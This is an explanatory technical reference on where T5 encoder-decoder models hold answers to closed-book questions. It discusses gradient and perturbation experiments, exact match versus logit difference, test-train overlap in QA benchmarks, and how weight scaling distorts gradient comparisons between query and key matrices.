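# Finding where encoder-decoder transformers hold the answers to closed-book questions, with gradients and component perturbation

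## Closed-book question answering and what it means to locate an answer

In closed-book question answering, a language model answers a question from its parameters alone, without a passage, database or search result to consult. The parameters are the hundreds of millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. When a person types "What is the capital of Japan?", the model receives only those words and outputs "Tokyo". The answer isn't in the input, so it has to come from the parameters.

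Researchers have tried to find which of the numbers, or which components of the network, such an answer depends on. In *A Peek Into the Memory of T5* (2022), Alkhaldi, Chu and Kurohashi looked for them in T5, a family of language models from Google. The Tokyo question is an example from their paper.

### Measuring what T5 had stored

T5, short for "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer", takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built it and pre-trained it mainly on about 750 GB of cleaned English web text (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). In their basic pre-training method, a program deletes 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from a passage, and the model learns to write the missing stretches.

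In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) wanted to know how many facts a model retains from pre-training. For example, a model might fill gaps in a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth during pre-training, and later be asked when he was born. To prepare T5 to answer such questions, they fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a narrower task, here pairs of questions and answers. They discarded the supporting documents that came with the datasets. They compare the resulting model to a student taking a closed-book exam, and a system that searches for documents to a student taking an open-book one.

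| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B, extra pre-training | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

The scores are the percentages of questions answered correctly on two sets of web queries and one set of quiz questions. Bigger models did better on all three. On Natural Questions, the best retrieval system in the comparison, which could look up information, scored 41.5%. The closed-book models scored lower, but not by a huge margin.

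The evidence favours pre-training over fine-tuning as the source of the facts. The model in the last row of the table trained for an additional 100,000 steps on restoring names and dates missing from Wikipedia sentences, and its TriviaQA score rose by ten points. When Roberts and colleagues used the same sentences but deleted random stretches instead, they saw no significant gain. Accuracy on held-out questions also levelled off after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly taught the model how to reply. This is weaker evidence than the small number of steps suggests, because each step covered nearly 200,000 tokens, enough for many short questions.

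None of this shows where in the network the facts are. Roberts and colleagues list this as one drawback of the approach, because an open-book system can usually show which document it used, whereas T5 spreads its knowledge over its parameters "in an inexplicable way".

### From the question to the answer

T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Its design closely follows the transformer that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for translation, with small changes. The sizes below are for T5-Large, which has 24 layers in the encoder and 24 in the decoder.

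The model first splits "What is the capital of Japan?" into tokens and looks up a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $x$, which goes into the first encoder layer.

Each encoder layer begins with **encoder self-attention**, which lets the tokens of the question exchange information. It has 16 attention heads working in parallel. Head $h$ multiplies $x$ by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token:

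$$Q^h = xW_q^h \qquad K^h = xW_k^h \qquad V^h = xW_v^h$$

It then compares every query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

$$\alpha^h = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^h (K^h)^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \qquad Z^h = \alpha^h V^h$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, 64 in T5-Large, and dividing by its square root keeps the comparison scores from growing too large. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If the row for "capital" puts 0.7 on "Japan", then 70% of the weight in that head's new vector for "capital" falls on the value vector of "Japan". (T5 also adds to each score a learned number that depends on how far apart the two tokens are.) Finally the layer joins the outputs of its $H$ heads and passes them through one more matrix:

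$$Z = \mathrm{concat}(Z^1, \ldots, Z^H)\,W_o$$

Queries and keys only determine how much weight each value vector gets in the sum. Changing $W_q$ can alter how much of Japan's value vector reaches "capital", but within that layer it cannot change what the vector contains.

Next comes the **feed-forward layer**, two matrices with a simple nonlinearity between them. In the form that Vaswani and colleagues gave it:

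$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the maximum sets the negative ones to zero, and the second matrix brings the vector back to 1,024. The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so at the position of "capital" it can respond to the combination of "capital" and "Japan" only if attention has already brought information from "Japan" there. The feed-forward layer also provides much of the model's capacity. Its two matrices contain about 8.4 million weights, compared with 4.2 million in the four attention matrices of the same encoder layer.

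Both steps have a residual connection, which adds a component's input to its output. Each component therefore adds a correction to a running total, and if an experimenter removes the component, the total still passes to the next one.

After 24 such layers the encoder has one finished vector per question token. The decoder now writes the answer, starting from a marker that opens the output. Each decoder layer has three parts:

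- **Decoder self-attention** works like the encoder's, except that a mask blocks every position from using later ones. The decoder can draw only on what it has already written.
- **Cross-attention** takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output. This is the decoder's only access to the question.
- A feed-forward layer follows, as in the encoder.

The last decoder layer produces a score for each of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks the most probable token, appends it to the output, and runs the decoder again, repeating until it produces an end marker. An answer such as "Kuala Lumpur" needs at least two tokens, and the second depends on the first through decoder self-attention.

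In open-book question answering, the passage contains the answer, so an attention head can place its weight there. Alkhaldi and colleagues point out that a closed-book model has only the question's tokens to attend to. If the answer is "Tokyo" and the question doesn't contain that word, no attention pattern over the question can place weight on it.

### Loss, gradient and exact match

Finding what an answer depends on requires a measure of how good the answer is. The experiments use two measures that can disagree.

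The **loss** measures how improbable the model finds the right answer. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, as Alkhaldi (2023), in *Studies on Question Answering in Open-Book and Closed-Book Settings*, sets out. Taking the negative logarithm gives, for a question $x$ and a correct answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_m$:

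$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Software often averages the loss over the tokens instead of summing it. If T5 gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. While computing the loss, the software feeds the decoder the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have generated different ones. T5's training also uses this method, called teacher forcing.

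The **gradient** is the rate at which the loss changes as a parameter or activation changes. An activation is any number the network computes during a run. For a weight $w$, the gradient is $\partial L / \partial w$. A gradient of 0.02 means that raising $w$ by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.00002. One backward pass computes the gradient for every weight. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, but an experimenter can also read the gradients without changing the weights. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so it can't reliably predict the effect of deleting a weight.

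**Exact match** (EM) is the percentage of questions for which the model's output equals an accepted answer after normalisation. For WebQuestions and TriviaQA, Roberts and colleagues lowercase the output and the accepted answers and strip articles, punctuation and repeated spaces. "Tokyo." matches "tokyo", but "Tokyo, Japan" does not, so some good answers count as wrong. Exact match is also all or nothing, so the probability of "Tokyo" can fall a long way without changing the score, as long as no other word becomes more likely.

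### What "where" can mean

The claim that T5 holds the capital of Japan in a certain layer could be about *storage*, meaning that the layer's weights encode the pairing of Japan with Tokyo and that different weights there would encode a different pairing. It could be about *routing*, meaning that the layer selects the relevant information or moves it from one place to another while the model answers. Or it could be about *dependence*, meaning that the model loses the answer if the layer is damaged.

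A made-up network shows how far apart these can be. Let one attention head copy "Japan" to the position of "capital". Two later feed-forward layers each contain the pairing, and each adds 4 points to the score of "Tokyo" when it finds "Japan" and "capital" together. "London" gets 3 points whatever the country, because it is a common answer. With only those two candidates, removing components gives the following:

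| Component removed | Score of "Tokyo" | Score of "London" | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 | Tokyo | 0.007 |
| Either feed-forward layer | 4 | 3 | Tokyo | 0.31 |
| Both feed-forward layers | 0 | 3 | London | 3.05 |
| The attention head | 0 | 3 | London | 3.05 |

An experimenter who removes one component at a time and measures exact match will conclude that the head is essential and that neither feed-forward layer matters. This is correct about which components the model depends on, but backwards about where the answer is stored. Each feed-forward layer holds a copy of the answer, while the head contains nothing about Tokyo and would copy "Malaysia" just as well. Loss is a better measure because it rises when either copy is removed, but it still ranks the head far above either layer.

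Removing the head would also stop the network from naming every other capital it knows. Something similar happens in real models. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks by Chang and colleagues for methods that locate memorised text. The methods could find neurons that contribute to a memorised sequence, but deleting those neurons often damaged recall of other sequences too. So even when damaging a component stops an answer, one has to check what else the damage affected.

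Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a different gap, in a real model with real facts. They used GPT-J, a decoder-only model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact they ran causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name in the input, restores an internal activation to its clean value, and measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers. Separately, they replaced each fact with a false one by editing the weights of a single feed-forward layer, and repeated this at different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, the edit should work best there.

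Tracing did not predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 almost always succeeded.

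An edit can override a stored fact without changing it, so a successful edit in layer 6 doesn't show that the facts were stored there or that tracing identified the wrong place. In the made-up network, a new component that gave "Osaka" 20 points would change the answer and leave both copies of the Tokyo pairing intact. Hase and colleagues establish that where restoring an activation brings the answer back is a separate question from where changing the weights changes the answer, and that in GPT-J the first location hardly predicts the second.

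### The 2022 study of T5

Alkhaldi and colleagues ask which parts of T5 are responsible for reaching an answer in closed-book question answering, and whether some parts matter much more than others. They use versions of T5 that Roberts and colleagues had already fine-tuned. They compute the gradients of the loss over a set of questions and compare them across weight matrices. They also add random noise to the queries, keys, values or feed-forward outputs and measure the drop in exact match. Finally, they remove attention heads or feed-forward layers, then measure the remaining accuracy and examine the wrong answers. They conclude from the gradients and the noise that queries matter most, and from the removals that some heads matter more than others. They also conclude from the wrong answers that the encoder finds the entity the question is after, while the decoder spells out its name. Each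 test changes part of the model, or estimates the effect of a small change, and records how the output responds, so the results are primarily evidence about what the output depends on. The researchers also draw conclusions about how T5 stores knowledge, which require a separate argument linking dependence to storage.

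## Choosing the model, the questions and the score

An experimenter first has to choose a trained model, a set of questions and a way to score the answers. These choices affect the result, and some can make the test measure something other than facts the model learned in pre-training.

### The T5 checkpoints

Alkhaldi and colleagues used three versions of T5, all with 24 layers in the encoder and 24 in the decoder.

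| | T5-Large | T5-11b | T5v1.1-xxl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 770 million | about 11 billion | about 11 billion |
| Length of a token's vector | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Heads per attention layer | 16 | 128 | 64 |
| Length of a query, key or value | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| Width of the feed-forward layer | 4,096 | about 65,000 | about 10,000 |
| Attention heads in the whole model | 1,152 | 9,216 | 4,608 |

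The last row counts encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention together. One head is 1/16 of an attention layer in T5-Large but 1/128 of one in T5-11b, so the effect of removing one head isn't comparable between them. The two large models differ in pre-training as well as shape. Pre-training included supervised tasks such as translation and summarisation for the original T5 models, but only unlabelled web text for the v1.1 models.

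All three checkpoints had extra pre-training with salient span masking, which hides names and dates in Wikipedia sentences for the model to fill in. This method raised T5-11B's TriviaQA score by ten points. For T5v1.1-xxl, Roberts and colleagues found that it raised the score from 32.8% to 35.2% on Natural Questions and from 35.6% to 42.8% on WebQuestions. Filling in a missing name is close to answering a question, so results from these checkpoints may not carry over to a T5 trained only to fill random gaps.

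The large models each have three fine-tuned versions, one each for Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. T5-Large has only a Natural Questions version, so all measurements on it use that dataset.

### Newer encoder-decoder models

Most large language models since T5 have used only a decoder, but Google has returned to the encoder-decoder design. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) built the T5Gemma models by copying the weights of Gemma 2, a decoder-only model, into both an encoder and a decoder, then training the result further. One of the smaller T5Gemma models has 24 layers, vectors of length 1,024 and 16 heads of size 64, the same as T5-Large, so an experimenter could repeat the T5 tests on it with few changes.

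T5Gemma could also help with a problem in the T5 experiments. It can answer Natural Questions without fine-tuning on the dataset, from a prompt with five example questions and answers. With 9 billion parameters in each half, it scored 43.1% this way. (The follow-up paper gives 28.6% for what seems to be the same model, with an identical TriviaQA score in both papers, so the scoring of Natural Questions probably changed.)

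The follow-up is T5Gemma 2, for which Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, merged decoder self-attention and cross-attention. If $X$ holds the decoder's vectors and $H$ the encoder's output, each head computes

$$Q = XW_q \qquad K = [X; H]\,W_k \qquad V = [X; H]\,W_v$$

and a single softmax divides the weight between the answer so far and the question. Removing a head therefore cuts off some access to both. To test access to the question alone, an experimenter would have to block only the weights on the encoder's positions.

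A third project, RedLLM, includes encoder-decoder models from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained these models and decoder-only ones on the same text, which would make it easier to tell whether a result is specific to encoder-decoder models.

No published study appears to have located closed-book answers in any of these newer models by perturbing their components. Most research on the internals of language models has used decoder-only ones, and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) discusses such research under decoder-only models. The closest work is *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), which applies causal tracing to mT5, the multilingual T5.

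### Questions the model has already seen

The version of Natural Questions used for these experiments has 79,168 training pairs. If a test question repeats one of them, the model may have learned the answer during fine-tuning. An experiment that traces such an answer to particular components may have located a memorised question-answer pair rather than a fact from pre-training.

Test questions and answers often also appear in the training set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, searched the training sets for each test answer. They also had annotators look there for paraphrases of 1,000 test questions from each dataset.

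| Share of test questions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in training set | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Question also appears, perhaps reworded | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

Most repeats are barely reworded. In a sample of 100, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two. For example, one test question is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set contains "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

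Lewis and colleagues then split the Natural Questions scores by type of overlap. Their comparison included T5-11B with salient span masking; BART, an encoder-decoder model from Facebook; and a simple program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
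| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying from the nearest question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the test set and T5-11B gets 77.2% of them right, which comes to about 25 of its 36.6 points. Roughly two thirds of its correct answers are therefore to questions that it had seen in some form. (The score is higher than the 34.8% that Roberts and colleagues report, probably because this copy also trained on the development questions.)

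That doesn't prove that T5 learned those answers in fine-tuning. People ask the same question repeatedly when the subject is popular, and popular facts also appear often in pre-training text. Lewis and colleagues point out that common answers, such as countries and public figures, are rarer among the questions with no overlap, so those questions are probably harder for other reasons too. But for a repeated question, we can't tell whether T5 learned the answer in pre-training or fine-tuning.

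The 9.4% in the last column is the best evidence that T5-11B draws on pre-training, since those answers were not in the training set used for fine-tuning. BART gets almost none of these questions right. There is no such breakdown for T5-Large, the main model in the locating experiments, but its overall score of 29.03% is only 2.3 points above the copying program's, so I expect a large share of its correct answers to be repeats from the training set too.

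An experimenter who wants to locate facts from pre-training should therefore use questions with no overlap. This leaves few to work with, because about 1,314 of the 3,610 test questions have no overlap and T5-11B answers only about 124 of those correctly.

### Controlling which facts the model has seen

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, took the opposite approach by supplying the facts themselves. They used SQuAD, which pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Only about 1% of its test questions repeat a training question. When they fine-tuned BART on the questions and answers alone, it scored 1.5% on SQuAD, compared with 23.0% on Natural Questions and 30.0% on WebQuestions.

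They then took small sets of passages and went through the following steps:

1. They continued BART's pre-training on the passages, with 30% of the tokens hidden at random.
2. They hid the words that answer the SQuAD questions and checked whether BART could restore them. They call this test reciting, and a restored answer counts only if the words after it are right too.
3. They fine-tuned BART on some of the questions about these passages and tested it on the others.

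| | 20 passages | 160 passages | 547 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting accuracy before question fine-tuning | 87.3% | 72.6% | 66.3% |
| Number of test questions | 10 | 93 | 306 |
| Questions answered correctly, by exact match | 10.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Questions answered correctly, by human judgement | 30.0% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| The same, without the extra pre-training | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| Reciting accuracy after question fine-tuning | 2.8% | 10.9% | 2.4% |

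BART could restore most of the missing answers but could correctly answer very few questions about them. For example, it had trained on a passage containing "Southern California, often abbreviated SoCal", but when asked for the abbreviation it output "Southern California". By human judgment, the extra pre-training added about two correct answers out of 93 and six out of 306.

Some of the missing answers were still in the parameters. When Wang and colleagues trained BART to write out the relevant passage before answering, the human-judged score on the 160-passage set rose from 6.5% to 20.4%. Adding markers to distinguish passages from questions also reduced the loss of reciting accuracy after fine-tuning. On the same set, accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 51.4%, so much of the original drop probably came from the model confusing the two tasks.

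The percentages shouldn't be applied to T5, because the test sets are small (30% of the smallest is three questions) and BART is weaker than T5-11B on new questions. The gap between reciting a fact and answering a question about it matters more, because a closed-book score counts only facts the model can give in answer to a question. A component that holds other facts would look useless.

### All questions, or only those answered correctly

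T5-Large answers 29.03% of Natural Questions correctly, so wrong answers dominate any average over the whole set. This is especially true of gradients. For a one-token answer to which the model gives probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score before the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = p - 1$$

A right answer with $p = 0.9$ gives −0.1, and a wrong one with $p = 0.01$ gives −0.99. If every question were like one of these two, the wrong answers would supply 96% of the total. This is only a rough guide, because the gradient of a weight deep in the network also depends on everything between it and the output.

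Alkhaldi and colleagues averaged their gradients over the whole validation set. They describe the result as showing where the model would change to correct itself, and they use noise to check whether the same components matter for correct answers. Using both experiments is reasonable, but they measure different things. If T5 never learned who won a minor election, the gradient shows which weights could most easily be changed to make the right name more likely, but it can't show where the answer is stored, because the model doesn't contain it.

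Using only correct answers, as Hase and colleagues did with their 652 facts, solves this, but correct answers include a higher share of repeated questions than the test set does. Accuracy also starts at 100% and can only fall, and answers that were barely right will flip under almost any disturbance. A drop therefore means little unless it is compared with the drop from disturbing other components of the same size. Ideally, an experimenter would report right and wrong answers separately and split the right ones by overlap.

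### What exact match misses

To see how many good answers exact match rejects, Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's supposedly wrong answers to Natural Questions by hand:

| Verdict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 93 | |
| Right, but phrased differently | 20 | "April 15th" for "April 15" |
| Right, but missing from the accepted answers | 20 | "Kennedy LC39B" for "Florida", as the place where the US launches space shuttles |
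| Question unanswerable without more context | 17 | the latest version of some software |

After correcting for this, they put T5's accuracy at 57.8%. The problem is worse for Natural Questions than for TriviaQA because Natural Questions has fewer accepted answers per question. Lewis and colleagues count an average of 1.2 in Natural Questions and 13.7 in TriviaQA.

In a perturbation experiment, the main risk with exact match is that a change in phrasing can look like a lost fact. If noise turns "10th century" into "10th", exact match marks the answer wrong although the model still produces the right century. Exact match can also stay the same while the right answer becomes much less likely. Continuous scores avoid this second problem. The **answer probability** is the probability that the model assigns to the accepted answer. The **logit difference** is the logit (the score before the softmax)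 of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

With "Tokyo" and "London" as the only candidates, the scores compare as follows:

| Logit of "Tokyo" | Logit of "London" | Logit difference | Probability of "Tokyo" | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.993 | right |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.953 | right |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.731 | right |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.269 | wrong |

Each row lowers the logit of "Tokyo" by 2, so the logit difference also falls by 2. The probability falls by 0.04 in the top row and by 0.46 in the bottom row. A probability-based measure would therefore make a component seem over ten times more important on a borderline question than on an easy one, even if the component did the same thing in both. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* also reports that a probability-based measure overstates the effect of some tokens in its tracing of mT5.

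One drawback of the logit difference is that it requires choosing a wrong answer to compare against. If damage makes "Osaka" the top answer, the difference between "Tokyo" and "London" may not change. It also applies to one token at a time, so for "Kuala Lumpur" one would normally measure it at "Kuala", since "Lumpur" is easy to predict given "Kuala". I think it is sensible to rank components by logit difference and report exact match alongside it, because exact match shows whether the answer changed.

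### How large a drop has to be

Exact match also has a sampling error, since another set of questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2903 \times 0.7097}{3610}} \approx 0.0076$$

or 0.76 percentage points. The figure of 3,610 is the size that Lewis and colleagues give for the Natural Questions test set. Alkhaldi and colleagues call theirs the validation set, but it is almost certainly the same one: the official test set is private, so researchers usually report results on the development questions. They also describe TriviaQA's evaluation set as over three times larger than the other two, which fits 11,313 questions against 3,610.

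A 95% interval around T5-Large's score therefore runs from about 27.5% to 30.5%. If one model scored 29.0% and another 28.2% on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points, so the 0.8-point gap would not be evidence that the first model was better.

But a perturbation experiment asks the same questions before and after the change, so most of this error cancels. Only the questions whose result changes matter. Suppose that removing some heads makes 60 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right. With $b = 60$ and $c = 30$, the drop and its standard error are

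$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{30}{3610} \approx 0.83 \text{ points} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 0.26 \text{ points}$$

The drop is now more than three times its standard error, although the two scores are the same as before. This calculation needs the result for each question, which a graph of overall accuracy doesn't provide.

Even with pairing, testing many components can produce false positives. If an experimenter removes each of T5-Large's 1,152 heads in turn and accepts any drop in score that would arise by chance 5% of the time, about 58 heads should pass even if none of them matter. Choosing heads on one half of the questions and measuring the drop on the other half would rule out most of these false positives.

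## Measuring gradients component by component

Alkhaldi and colleagues begin with gradients, which let them compare all the components at once without first guessing which to perturb. They reason that if a small change to a weight matrix strongly affects the loss, the model depends on that matrix to reach the answer.

### The procedure

They take T5-Large and the validation questions of Natural Questions, and go through four steps:

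1. They run the model on a question and compute the loss against the gold answer, meaning the answer that the dataset lists as correct, for all its tokens in one go.
2. They back-propagate the loss to get the gradient of every weight, but do not update the weights. Every question therefore meets the same model.
3. They average the gradients within each weight matrix. In one head of T5-Large, $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ each have 64 × 1,024 weights, so 65,536 gradients become one number. They also average $W_o$ and the two feed-forward matrices, which have about 4.2 million weights each.
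4. They average the results over all the questions.

This gives 3,456 numbers for queries, keys and values, three for each of the 1,152 heads. They plot these numbers as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each head.

### What the map shows

In all three kinds of attention, almost all the visible gradient is in $W_q$. $W_v$ shows a little, while $W_k$, $W_o$ and both feed-forward matrices show almost none. T5-11b and T5v1.1-xxl gave similar results. The paper presents the map only as colours, so readers can't tell how many times larger the gradient in $W_q$ is.

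The gradient of $W_q$ also varies with depth. It is largest in the later layers for encoder self-attention and cross-attention, and in the middle layers for decoder self-attention.

Alkhaldi and colleagues suspected that the other matrices had small gradients because T5's mistakes were small. When they labelled the answers by type, such as place or date, most wrong answers had the same type as the gold answer. Changing one city to another might need only a small correction, whereas changing a city to a date might require a change to $W_v$. To test this, they replaced each gold answer with a random one of a different type and measured the gradients again. The gradients for $W_q$ grew slightly, and those for the other attention matrices hardly changed.

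This result also weakens the case that the map shows where knowledge is stored. Suppose the target for "What is the capital of Japan?" changes from "Tokyo" to "1945", which T5 presumably doesn't store as an answer to that question. If the maps for the two targets look nearly the same, most of what they show can't depend on the answer. Queries may matter for any output, or the pattern may come from how T5 scales its weights.

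In a further experiment, they fine-tuned a T5 that had not yet trained on Natural Questions and measured its gradients during training. $W_q$ had the largest gradients throughout. After 50 and 250 steps the decoder had much larger gradients than the encoder, but after 1,000 and 2,000 steps the encoder's were larger. One possible reason is that the model first has to learn to write short answers, which depends mostly on the decoder. This would fit the finding by Roberts and colleagues that accuracy levels off after a few hundred steps, but nobody has tested this explanation.

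Alkhaldi and colleagues infer from the small gradients of $W_k$ and $W_v$ that fine-tuning left these matrices unchanged, probably because pre-training had already set them well. But a gradient doesn't show how far a weight moves. T5's usual optimiser, Adafactor, divides out the typical size of a matrix's gradients and sets the step in proportion to the size of its weights. A matrix with small gradients can therefore change by the same percentage as one with large gradients. Subtracting the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned ones would test the inference directly.

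### Queries as a map

$W_q$ gets large gradients and $W_k$ gets small ones, even though both multiply the same input. Alkhaldi and colleagues attribute this to the order of multiplication. In $QK^T$, each row belongs to a query and each column to a key, and the softmax makes every row sum to 1. They argue that the model learns this distinction and learns to change the queries.

From this they build an account of how T5 stores knowledge. A query only sets the weights on the value vectors, so it can change the length of each vector's contribution but not its direction. They propose that as the layers add up these contributions, the total comes to point at the place in the embedding space that represents the answer. The queries guide the total there through the weights they set.

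This accurately describes what queries do inside one layer, but it applies to keys too. It also doesn't explain where the arrows get their directions. If a weighted sum of value vectors points at "Tokyo", something other than the queries must supply vectors that make such a sum possible. The map metaphor describes routing rather than storage.

### Comparing the gradients of $W_q$ and $W_k$

The following derivation was written for this reference and is not from the 2022 paper. Its purpose is to check whether a larger gradient for $W_q$ shows that queries matter more than keys.

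Take one head and write the token vectors as columns, so that token $i$ has the query $W_q x_i$ and token $j$ has the key $W_k x_j$. The score that goes into the softmax, also called the attention logit, is

$$s_{ij} = (W_q x_i)^T (W_k x_j)$$

Let $g_{ij} = \partial L / \partial s_{ij}$ be the gradient of the loss on that logit. Adding the same number to every logit in a row doesn't change the softmax, so it can't change the loss either. Hence

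$$\sum_j g_{ij} = 0$$

If raising the attention on some tokens would lower the loss, raising it on others must increase the loss. Now combine the token vectors using these gradients as weights:

$$d_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, x_j$$

The chain rule then gives both gradients:

$$\nabla W_q = \sum_i (W_k d_i)\, x_i^T \qquad\qquad \nabla W_k = \sum_i (W_q x_i)\, d_i^T$$

In cross-attention $x_i$ comes from the decoder and $x_j$ from the encoder, but the formulas are the same.

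The two expressions contain the same $x_i$ and the same $d_i$. For a single query token, the ratio of their norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla W_q \rVert}{\lVert \nabla W_k \rVert} = \frac{\lVert W_k d \rVert \,/\, \lVert d \rVert}{\lVert W_q x \rVert \,/\, \lVert x \rVert}$$

The numerator measures how much $W_k$ stretches $d$, and the denominator measures how much $W_q$ stretches $x$. So $W_q$ has the larger gradient when $W_k$ stretches $d$ more than $W_q$ stretches $x$. The row-by-row softmax constrains $d$, but $d$ appears in both gradients, so the order of multiplication doesn't by itself make one norm larger than the other.

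Dividing $W_q$ by a number $c$ and multiplying $W_k$ by $c$ leaves every logit unchanged, so the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities. But $\nabla W_q$ becomes $c$ times larger and $\nabla W_k$ becomes $c$ times smaller, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of $c^2$. Two copies of T5 that behave identically on every question can therefore have very different gradient maps.

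A small example has vectors of length 2:

$$W_q = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad W_k = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The query token is $x$, the two key tokens are $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and the gradients on their logits are 0.5 and −0.5. (The 0.5 is arbitrary, since both weight gradients are proportional to it.) Then $d = 0.5\,(3,1) - 0.5\,(1,3) = (1,-1)$, and

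$$\nabla W_q = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6&2\\-3&-1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \nabla W_k = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The table summarises each gradient matrix in several ways, before and after rescaling with $c = 2$.

| Summary of the gradients | $W_q$ | $W_k$ | $W_q$, rescaled | $W_k$, rescaled |
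|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean of absolute values | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Norm | 7.07 | 4.47 | 14.14 | 2.24 |
| Each gradient times its weight, summed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The ratio of the norms rises from 1.6 to 6.3, although the head's behaviour hasn't changed. The last row doesn't depend on $c$, because when a weight shrinks, its gradient grows by the same factor. The sum equals $\sum_{ij} g_{ij} s_{ij}$ for both matrices, so this fairer score always gives queries and keys equal importance, in any head of any model.

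### T5's attention scaling

The rescaling argument matters more because T5's query and key matrices start at different sizes. The attention formula given earlier, which Alkhaldi and colleagues also use, divides each logit by $\sqrt{d_k}$, but T5 leaves this division out. According to a comment in the code for MT3, a music-transcription model that uses the T5 design (Hugging Face copy, 2022), T5 builds the scaling into the initial weights instead. The code draws $W_q$ and $W_k$ from the same kind of distribution and then divides $W_q$ by the square root of the head dimension.

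For T5-Large, with vectors of length 1,024 and heads of size 64, the standard deviations of the initial weights are

$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1024}} \approx 0.031 \qquad\qquad \sigma_q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1024 \times 64}} \approx 0.0039$$

The initialiser for LongT5, a T5 variant for long inputs, uses the same two formulas. Its code appears in *huggingface transformers initializing attention weights in t5*, a programming question reposted on Lightrun.

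$W_q$ therefore starts out 8 times smaller than $W_k$. A random matrix stretches vectors in proportion to the size of its entries, so before any training the gradient of $W_q$ should be about 8 times larger than that of $W_k$. The factor should also be about 8 for T5v1.1-xxl, which has heads of size 64 too, and about 11 for T5-11b, which has heads of size 128. It would be about 1 in a standard transformer, which divides the logits explicitly and starts both matrices at the same size.

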